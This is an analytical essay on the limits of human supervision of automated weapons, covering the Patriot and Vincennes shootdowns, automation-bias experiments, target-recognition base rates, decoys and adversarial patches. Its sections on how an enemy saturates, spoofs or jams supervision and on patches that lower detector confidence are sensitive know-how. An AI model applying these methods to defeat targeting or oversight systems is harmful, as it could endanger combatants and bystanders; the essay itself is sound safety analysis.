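A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, reaches a ship about 67 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 20 kilometres. If an operator needs 15 seconds to examine a track (the radar's record of one moving object) and decide whether it is hostile, there is plenty of time to assess a single missile. Ten missiles detected at once would take 150 seconds to assess, so the operator could finish only four before they arrive.

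One operator can examine at most *D*/(*vt*) tracks, where *D* is the radar's detection distance, *v* is the tracks' speed and *t* is the time per decision. Here that is 20,000/(300 × 15), or 4.4. Against missiles three times as fast, the limit is 1.5, so the operator can finish examining only one.

There is even less time than these figures suggest, because the ship has to fire well before the missiles arrive. If it must launch its interceptors while the missiles are still 8 kilometres away, only 40 seconds remain, which is enough for two tracks.

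More operators help, up to a point. With the full 67 seconds available, two people with five tracks each would need 75 seconds, still too long. Three could handle ten tracks if they divided them perfectly, but the attacker could send fifteen missiles, which would again give each operator five tracks.

The default determines what happens to the unexamined tracks. If an operator must approve each shot, the ship does not fire at them, and any that are missiles may hit it. If the operator only has a veto, the ship fires at all of them, including any airliner. A crew that expects only missiles will reasonably prefer the veto, but it may be wrong about what is in the air.

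### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept warheads at the edge of space, where little else could be mistaken for one, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

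When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered this a great success, although later investigators disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed. By 2002, official guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

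US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army Research Laboratory).

The Tornado was shot down first, in March 2003. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks largely by how they fly, and it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew saw a missile symbol on their screen, apparently heading towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence accidents, reports that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made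 the decision. The British inquiry listed contributing factors including the software's criteria for recognising such missiles, the crew's training and the condition of the Tornado's own identification equipment.

After that, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the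 F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had shot at.

The standby procedure added a human decision, as intended, but it also turned a routine order to prepare into an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board concluded that the available evidence justified aborting the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

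Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that an operator confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. The Army therefore could not have prevented every incident simply by keeping Patriot in that mode. Requiring an operator's approval does not add much protection if the operator has ten seconds to decide and no information except the machine's own classification.

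### What the Army's studies found

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers traced the problem to years before the war, when trials showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and the warnings did not reach the training courses. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing and surprising scenarios.

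A decade later, Hawley concluded that when a crew lacks proper training, the weapon it supervises becomes "a de facto fully automated system". He was also no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and he thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

The 2003 shootdowns support the first conclusion better than the second. They show what happened when undertrained crews supervised a weapon with a known fault, but not how an expert crew would have performed. For the broader claim, Hawley relies on research in other fields, such as aviation, where people who mostly monitor a machine lose track of the situation and are slow to take over. He had summarised much of this research in a 1992 paper for the Army. After the war, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened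 to Patriot.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks it effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. There were no more missiles to shoot down after that.

### The Vincennes

The worst accident in this record began with a crew's mistake. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's combined radar and weapon control system for air defence. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar. That was more than twenty times as long as the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

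The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but it was climbing, and Aegis displayed it as climbing. Bode and Watts link the misreading to a change of track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number another ship was using. Meanwhile, 4474 went to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that was descending. The captain did not know about the change, and the officer in charge of air defence did not check the altitude on the display.

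Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues write that it did and that the crew failed to recognise this. According to the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, Aegis could not determine aircraft types at all and left that to human judgement. The investigation is the more direct source. In both accounts, the screen showed the correct altitude.

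The crew therefore had the information, a working connection to the weapon and, by the standards of air defence, a good deal of time, but they misunderstood the situation. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and were on the first Aegis cruiser to see combat. The crew made the wrong decision, but the confusing numbering made the error easier to make. The operators may well have believed they were reading the machine's output correctly, although people often cite the case as an example of trusting a machine too little.

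### The Navy's adjustable rules

The Navy has kept people more involved than the Army has. Aegis can also engage by itself, but its crew can automate parts of the job separately by switching on rules that the Navy calls doctrines. One doctrine sends identification queries to aircraft within a chosen area. Another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile according to their position, speed and course. A third removes apparent clutter, such as weather, from the display. Aegis can either point out threats for the crew to engage manually or fire at whatever meets set criteria unless someone halts it.

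With Aegis, a captain can automate the sorting of tracks while keeping the decision to fire, and several qualified sailors share the work of identifying a track. Patriot can also identify tracks automatically without firing automatically, so the difference between the two systems is one of degree. But Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

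Human supervision has its limits as well. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns crews that the identification equipment may be faulty and tells them to send aircraft to look. But if time is short and there is still no correct reply, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Even a crew trained to doubt its equipment therefore follows a fixed rule when time runs out, and must treat an airliner with a broken transponder as hostile.

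Nobody seems to have published figures that show whether the Navy's approach has caused fewer accidents per ambiguous track than the Army's, and there are too few known shootdowns to compare the two.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

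The participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, each did ten more with only 7 or 10 seconds per picture and some features hidden. In most of these rounds, participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

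How often people switched their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. If that is right, a short course on an AI weapon could make operators trust it more than they should. But the experiment compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. Switching also does not necessarily show bias, because half of the suggestions were correct. Participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

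In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also young and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
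|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice (same share) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were also much better at the task, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers treat the last row as algorithm aversion, but the number of rounds they analysed suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to switch. It therefore probably overstates distrust of the AI.

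Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description hardly affected the public. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, provided the tests resembled the conditions of use. But a crew told that its weapon did well in trials may trust it just as much when an enemy is feeding it false signals, which the trials may not have covered.

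These results are encouraging but only partly relevant to supervision. The cadets were volunteers who took a short survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier, before most people had used modern AI. More importantly, the experiment measured errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. A human-on-the-loop operator typically makes errors of omission, such as not stepping in when the weapon is about to do something wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for errors of omission.

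They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If this applies to weapons, improving a weapon will make its operator worse at catching the mistakes that remain. The combination may still be safer overall, but multiplying the improved weapon's error rate by the rate at which operators missed errors in an older, less accurate version could overstate its safety.

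### How an enemy attacks supervision

The accidents above happened without anyone trying to mislead the operators. An enemy who understands the four premises can deliberately undermine each one.

The simplest way to weaken supervision is saturation. A cheap decoy takes up the same 15 seconds of an operator's attention as a real missile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon picks a wrong target in 2 percent of its engagements, and an operator with enough time catches half of these errors, leaving 1 percent. If an attack leaves the operator time to examine only four tracks in ten, the operator catches a fifth of the errors, and 1.6 percent remain. Most of the benefit of supervision is lost, although the operator is working as well as before and the weapon has not changed.

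An enemy can also put false tracks on the screen. The F/A-18 shootdown began with a false track that arose by accident, and a skilled jammer might be able to produce a similar one deliberately. The crew would then see a clear picture of something that is not there. False tracks are useful to an attacker even if the operators recognise them. After a week of alarms that all turn out to be decoys, a crew may start dismissing alarms, or may stop checking what the weapon fires at because it seems to hit only decoys.

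The third method is to cut the operators' link, either to the weapon or to people who have information they lack. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew's Tor-M1, a missile launcher with its own short-range radar, was probably not connected to the wider radar network. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops hours earlier, and the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian commander's account, cited by Bode and Watts, the crew mistook the airliner for one of these missiles and tried to get authorisation, but could not get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. They had about ten seconds to decide, and they fired.

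Iran had an interest in blaming circumstances, so the account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the crew had full control of their weapon but could not reach the only people who could have told them about the airliner. The case also shows the weak point of the US Air Force's 2003 remedy for Patriot, which was to require approval from a higher headquarters. This brings in better information, but it makes the defence depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

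An enemy can jam the link between a loitering munition and its distant operator, and even a delay limits supervision. If the munition's final dive lasts ten seconds, and jamming delays the video and the abort order by three seconds each, the operator has four seconds to notice a mistake and react. If the link fails completely, the operator can't supervise the munition at all, and what happens next depends on its fallback action.

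### Is "human in the loop" misleading?

Some critics think supervision can be worse than useless. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, made this case in a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. He called it "a design failure" to employ someone merely to sign off on what a machine does. People stop paying attention when they have almost nothing to do, and they gradually lose the skills they need to supervise the machine.

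His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with obscure error messages, and operators had to press a key to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing the key, in some cases dozens or hundreds of times a day. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

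The Therac-25 example fits some weapons better than others. Its operators could not see the dose and had no independent way to check it, much like a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a screen. The Vincennes crew did have the means to check. Dickerson argues persuasively that supervision fails when operators merely approve, but his argument does not show that it fails when they have their own information and more to do than approve.

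He also claims that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates confidence without control. If nothing else changes, an operator who catches one error in five is better than no operator. But the claim becomes plausible if people relax other limits because an operator is present. Directive 3000.09 creates some risk of this, since supervision helps certain defensive weapons avoid the senior review. If the operator in practice has ten seconds and sees only a symbol on a screen, the weapon avoids that review even though the supervision provides very little control.

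The war in Iran has brought the same argument into Congress. The US military reportedly used an AI system called Maven extensively in the war to find and process targets faster. A Ukrainian drone developer said the strike on a school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This dispute is about decision aids, which recommend targets to people, rather than about autonomous weapons. It is relevant here only because someone who approves a recommendation in a hurry faces much the same problem as someone who supervises a weapon.

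### Training, displays and selective automation

Defenders of supervision reply that militaries can fix the causes of these failures. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy ran a seven-year research programme and redesigned parts of the Aegis display to remove obvious sources of error. Some specialists still doubt that even the best crew could handle so much data under stress. But better design can solve problems like the change of track number, for example by alerting everyone following a track when its number changes.

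Explanations on the screen are a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs make users verify the machine's output themselves, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. But verification takes time. A display that makes the operator check two independent sources might raise the time per track from 15 seconds to 25, and the operator in the example above would then finish two tracks instead of four.

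The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets' results fit the idea that military education helps, but they do not prove it, because cadets differ from other students in many ways. The Army's experience is less encouraging. It added more oversight of Patriot's firing decisions, taught crews to question the system's classifications and put incidents like those of 2003 into their training. Yet Hawley reported that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 trial of new software and a new command post. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so the trial is better evidence of how well the Army trained its crews than of what training could achieve. In 2017, Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Courses had not become much longer, and the Army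 still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

Good training therefore probably helps, but it is expensive and armies find it hard to sustain. It also doesn't give operators more time. In 67 seconds, an expert who needs 8 seconds per track instead of 15 can examine eight tracks rather than four, but in an attack by twenty missiles most would still go unexamined.

Selective automation addresses the shortage of time. Hawley accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires a high degree of automation, and warns that operators who intervene too much can also cause the defence to fail. With selective automation, the crew makes its main decision in advance, for example that for the next half hour the weapon may fire by itself at ballistic missiles, while every track that might be an aircraft still needs approval. People are better at decisions like this, which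 they can make calmly and with outside information, than at judging ten tracks in a minute. The F/A-18 case shows that everyone must also know which mode the weapon is in, and that no routine order should release it by accident.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that demands for human control assume people will micromanage their machines, which becomes impractical as machines grow more numerous and capable. They propose that people instead command machines roughly as officers command subordinates, by setting the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and then monitoring progress. They illustrate the idea with a fictional scenario, not an experiment. This style of command depends on trust and shared understanding, and, as they partly acknowledge, it is unclear how far these apply to a machine. A lieutenant ordered to defend a sector does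 not need to be told not to shoot down an airliner, but a weapon has only the constraints that someone has managed to express in terms its sensors can measure.

Both approaches move human judgement to a point where there is time to exercise it, but they lose most of the protection against surprises that made supervision attractive. For example, once the crew has released the weapon against ballistic missiles, a friendly aircraft is safe only if the weapon can tell it from a missile.

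## Narrow target classes

Limiting a weapon to a class of targets depends on its ability to recognise that class. An order to attack only tanks protects a bus if the weapon can tell the two apart, but it does not protect a tank that nobody should attack.

### Matching a signature

The oldest target classes are defined by a signature, a few physical measurements that distinguish one kind of object from others. An anti-radar munition measures a radar's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them, and compares the results with a stored library of radar signatures. A sea mine senses a passing ship's magnetism or noise. An anti-ship missile may measure how strongly a vessel reflects radar and how long it appears to be.

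Measurements never match the library exactly, so the designer has to set a tolerance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an entry describes a radar transmitting at 3,000 megahertz, and the munition accepts anything within 2 percent. It would accept a signal at 2,960 megahertz and reject one at 3,100. With a tolerance of 1 percent, it would also reject the signal at 2,960, which may come from an enemy radar on a slightly different setting. With a tolerance of 5 percent, it would accept the signal at 3,100, which may come from a coastguard station. Measuring more features helps, but every kind of target recognition involves some trade-off between missing real targets and accepting false ones.

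Signatures have advantages for keeping a weapon within limits. A radar must transmit to work, so the enemy cannot hide its signal without giving up its use. An officer can also read the library entry before launch and know roughly what the munition will accept as a target. But the enemy can change the radar's settings or set up a cheap transmitter that sends the same signal. A civilian owner may also use the same model of radar, as in the airport case.

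### Learning from pictures

No simple measurement identifies a tank in a camera picture, because the tank may be green or covered in snow, and the camera may see it from above or half hidden behind a barn. Engineers therefore train a classifier, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. They feed it labelled pictures and adjust the numbers until it gives the right labels high scores. A detector does the same for a whole scene, marking each object it finds with a box and a score. The designer then chooses the score above which the weapon may attack.

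The classifier learns to recognize tanks from training pictures, so there is no written rule that an officer could read the way they can read a radar library. It may have learned to detect turrets and tracks, or the churned mud around most of the tanks in those pictures.

Wood and colleagues describe the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock onto fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the software on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose still pictures with care. A set of 800,000 pictures is large if they are varied, but very small if they all show the same few vehicles on one test range. It also matters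 how many show things that are not targets.

A weapon will encounter kinds of objects that were not in its classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and cars. It computes a raw score for each class. A standard final step then raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving percentages that add up to 100. If a combine harvester gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for car, the percentages are about 84, 11 and 4. The 84 percent means only that the harvester looks more like a tank than like a lorry or a car, and it may not look much like a tank.

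One remedy is to add a category for everything else and train the program on harvesters, buses and sheds. This works for objects similar to those in the training pictures, but the pictures cannot cover everything that is not a tank. Engineers can also use open-set recognition, in which the program measures how far a new picture lies from anything in its training set and rejects whatever is too unfamiliar.

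Real targets also change. In the spring of 2024, Russian crews began covering tanks with sheet-metal sheds to protect them from drones, and from the air some looked more like farm buildings than vehicles. A weapon that rejected unfamiliar shapes would have spared them. If engineers loosened the test to include them, the weapon would become more likely to mistake an actual shed for a tank. Retraining on new pictures is the better answer. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software needs continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate. But a retrained classifier may make different mistakes from the one the military tested.

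### Ten tanks among a thousand vehicles

When targets are rare, most attacks can be mistakes even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a classifier recognises 95 percent of the tanks but mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. If the weapons examine every vehicle and attack all those classified as tanks, they will attack 9.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles on average. More than half of the attacks will be mistakes, although the classifier is right about 99 percent of the time.

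The enemy can make this worse with decoys. If they add 20 dummy tanks and the recogniser accepts 80 percent of them, there are 16 more false targets, and real tanks fall to about 27 percent of attacks. In general, the share of attacks that hit real targets is

*tT* / (*tT* + *fN* + *dD*),

where *T*, *N* and *D* are the numbers of targets, civilian objects and decoys in the area, and *t*, *f* and *d* are the rates at which the recogniser accepts each.

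| Area | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Decoys attacked | Share of attacks on real tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 tanks, 1,000 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 10 | 0 | 49% |
| The same, with 20 decoys | 9.5 | 10 | 16 | 27% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 7 | 1 | 12 | 35% |

The first three rows describe the same recogniser. A maker could test it in nearly empty countryside, truthfully report that 99 percent of its attacks hit tanks, and then sell it to an army that uses it near a town.

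The last row assumes that a stricter threshold lowers the acceptance rates to 70 percent for tanks, 0.1 percent for civilian vehicles and 60 percent for decoys. The weapons then attack one civilian vehicle instead of ten, but also about a quarter fewer tanks. For most armies near most towns, that would be worthwhile. The stricter threshold reduces attacks on decoys much less, because their makers design them to look like tanks.

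To reach 95 percent without decoys among 1,000 civilian vehicles, the recogniser could mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a tank, and demonstrating that error rate would take thousands of trials. A planner could get the same result with the original recogniser by finding a smaller area that contains all ten tanks but only 50 civilian vehicles. Narrowing the area is often easier than making a recogniser twenty times better, provided the weapon can determine its own position.

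The calculation also depends on the number of munitions. If only ten fly, and each attacks the first object it accepts, they will hit on average about five tanks and five civilian vehicles without decoys, or 2.7 tanks, 2.8 civilian vehicles and 4.5 decoys with them. The decoys therefore protect civilians as well as tanks, but only until the commander sends more munitions to make up for those that hit decoys.

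An attacker with plenty of munitions may not care about recognition errors. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons from November 2026, argues that the number of weapons would completely offset a 25 percent error rate in their algorithms. This is plausible militarily, since three drones in four would still go where Russia wanted. But the number of errors grows with the number of drones. If 1,000 drones each had a 25 percent chance of choosing the wrong object, about 250 would do so. Launching more drones makes up for missed targets but not for harm to bystanders, and a state that ignores this harm has little reason to pay for a better recogniser.

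### Decoys in war

Decoys worked long before weapons had classifiers. Ukrainian officials said in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian operators had chosen those targets from drone pictures, so the decoys fooled people rather than software. The officials had a motive to promote the story, but the tactic makes economic sense because a wooden launcher costs far less than a cruise missile.

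CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. The study draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in presenting their products favorably. It also says that difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets is one of the limitations that have slowed the technology's use. Both statements can be true, because software trained on many pictures of one type of decoy may notice small differences that a tired soldier misses, yet still fail when the enemy builds a new type.

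Software also makes mistakes that people would not. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres across their wings. A person can still recognise these as bombers, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

Adding a second sensor makes a weapon harder to deceive. A wooden tank gives off no engine heat and reflects radar differently from a steel one, so a weapon that checks its camera picture against heat or radar could reject it. Better decoys imitate those signals too, but they cost more. This helps the attacker even if some decoys still work, because the defender can afford fewer of them.

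### Printed patterns

Researchers have also fooled detectors with adversarial patches, printed patterns that a computer has designed to lower a detector's score. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report physical tests on civilian cars seen from above. Some footage was shot from about 40 metres up in a side street, and the rest from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The patches were either a poster-sized sheet on the car's roof or printed strips on the ground around it. The footage came to 7,351 frames of three cars, parked and moving, in sun and shade. The paper's table of physical results cites an earlier publication, so the footage may be older than the paper.

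Woo and Lee measured how much of its usual confidence the detector kept when a pattern was present.

| Test | Confidence kept |
|---|---|
| Side street, sheet on the roof | 20–34% |
| Side street, strips around the car, in sun | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, sheet on the roof, in shade | 21% |
| Car park, sheet on the roof, in sun | 51% and 75% |

Whether the pattern hides the car depends on the weapon's threshold for attacking. If the detector normally gives the car a score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that leaves 34 percent of that score lowers it to 0.31, and the weapon does not attack. A pattern that leaves 75 percent lowers it only to 0.68, so the weapon still attacks.

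In the tests on computer-edited pictures, the strips worked best, cutting confidence by 86 percent against 73 percent for the roof sheet, but outdoors in the side street the roof sheet did better. An army that tested its camouflage or its recogniser only in simulation could easily choose the wrong one. The edited pictures also show that part of the effect does not depend on the design. The detector scored 56 percent on a standard measure of accuracy with no pattern, 20 percent with a random roof sheet and 6 percent with the designed one. Simulated bad weather alone lowered the score from 56 to 34 percent.

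These results probably overstate the danger to a modern weapon in some ways. The detector was YOLOv3, a 2018 model, with no special training against such patterns, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. A military recogniser would probably be newer and secret, and might also use an infrared camera, which may barely pick up printed colours.

Secrecy may not last, though, because drones crash and the enemy collects them. Ukrainian investigators could read the targeting code in one recovered Russian drone because it was unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, which slows copying. An enemy who gets past the encryption can test patterns against the actual recogniser, much as the researchers did.

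Defences have a poor record against such an enemy. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked nine newly published defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. Many of the defences had worked against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed for them. The work used digital pictures, and defences have improved since, but the results are still a reason to distrust a defence that only its developers have tested.

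The patterns in Woo and Lee's paper make a weapon overlook vehicles, so its user loses a target but harms no bystander. A pattern that made a bus look like a tank would be far more dangerous, but Woo and Lee did not test for that. Such a pattern would be less useful to an enemy in ordinary fighting, though an enemy might try it to discredit the weapon or make its owner stop using it.

### Right type, wrong target

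Using a target class conflates what an object is with whether attacking it is lawful. Even a perfect recogniser could establish only that an object is a tank, not that attacking it at that moment is lawful.

| Object | Permitted type? | Lawful to attack? | Information the weapon would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank in combat | Yes | Generally yes | Its shape, and whose it is |
| Tank whose crew is surrendering | Yes | Not while the crew would be hit | What the crew is doing, or has agreed by radio |
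| Tank that friendly troops have captured | Yes | No | Who has it now |
| Old tank on a war memorial | Yes | Generally no | That it is a monument |
| Enemy radar beside a hospital | Yes | Only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive | What is nearby, and what destroying the radar would gain |
| Civilian lorry carrying shells | No | Generally yes | What is under the tarpaulin |

Soldiers in Ukraine constantly have to work out which side a tank belongs to, because both armies inherited the same Soviet models and have captured many more tanks from each other. They rely on painted marks, the tank's location and information from their own headquarters. A drone might be trained to recognize the marks, but mud can cover them and the enemy can copy them.

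The radar beside the hospital poses a different problem, because the military advantage of destroying it depends on the attacker's plan. Destroying it may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid and very little the day after. The weapon can't work this out by measuring the radar, so the commander has to judge the advantage before launch and express that judgement as some other limit, such as an exclusion zone around the hospital.

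A narrower target class often still includes targets that the weapon should not attack. An order to attack only one model of tank makes the weapon less likely to hit a lorry, but it does not protect a surrendering crew, because a crew can surrender in any model. A class such as "tanks that are firing" is better, because neither a surrendering crew nor a tank kept as a memorial would be firing. However, the weapon would then ignore most legitimate targets, including a tank waiting in ambush.

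### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided the most experience with image recognition on weapons, but most of these weapons can recognise less than their publicity suggests. The common form is terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last part of its flight. A pilot flies the drone by video, sees a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores how that patch of the picture looks, finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the video link near the target, the drone continues by itself.

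The operator has chosen the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous, and its software does not need to be able to identify a tank. The software may therefore fail to detect that its lock has slipped from the tank to a bush beside it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russia's Lancet-3 drones had such trouble with their lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved away at the last minute.

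Targets are harder to tell apart at longer range. CSIS reports that developers have extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long is about 26 pixels across at 300 metres but only about 8 pixels at 1 kilometre, where a lorry looks much the same. A lens with a narrower field of view makes the target larger in the image but covers less ground.

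The pilot can be equally unsure what the target is. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a strike at 20 kilometres on "what appeared to be a Russian tank". The pilot said the strike would have been impossible without the AI guidance, which may well be true, but better steering does not make it more certain that the object was a tank.

The best-known figure for how well the technology works comes from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS describes this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but the range is really 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 percent) to eight times (from 10 to 80 percent). CSIS also reports that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is roughly the same claim, since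 if 12 percent of drones succeed, a target takes about eight drones on average.

These estimates come from interviews, not from a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Units may have given the new drones to their best pilots or used them on easier targets. Success was also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The improvement is probably real, because jamming used to bring down so many drones in their last few hundred metres, but its exact size is uncertain.

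The claim has also changed as others have repeated it. Breaking Defense (2025) opened its report on the study by describing AI models that Ukraine had retrained on combat data, although CSIS credits the improvement to autonomous navigation. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, citing data from the British broadcaster Forces News, says AI can make even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. None of these figures measures how often the software locks onto the wrong kind of object, which matters most for a target class. Nobody seems to have published that rate for any drone in this war.

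The technology's spread is better documented. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS, or about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Trench Art, a publication on the war, dates large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Ukraine's ministry also describes a further step, actual target recognition, in which drones analyse live video during the final approach to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

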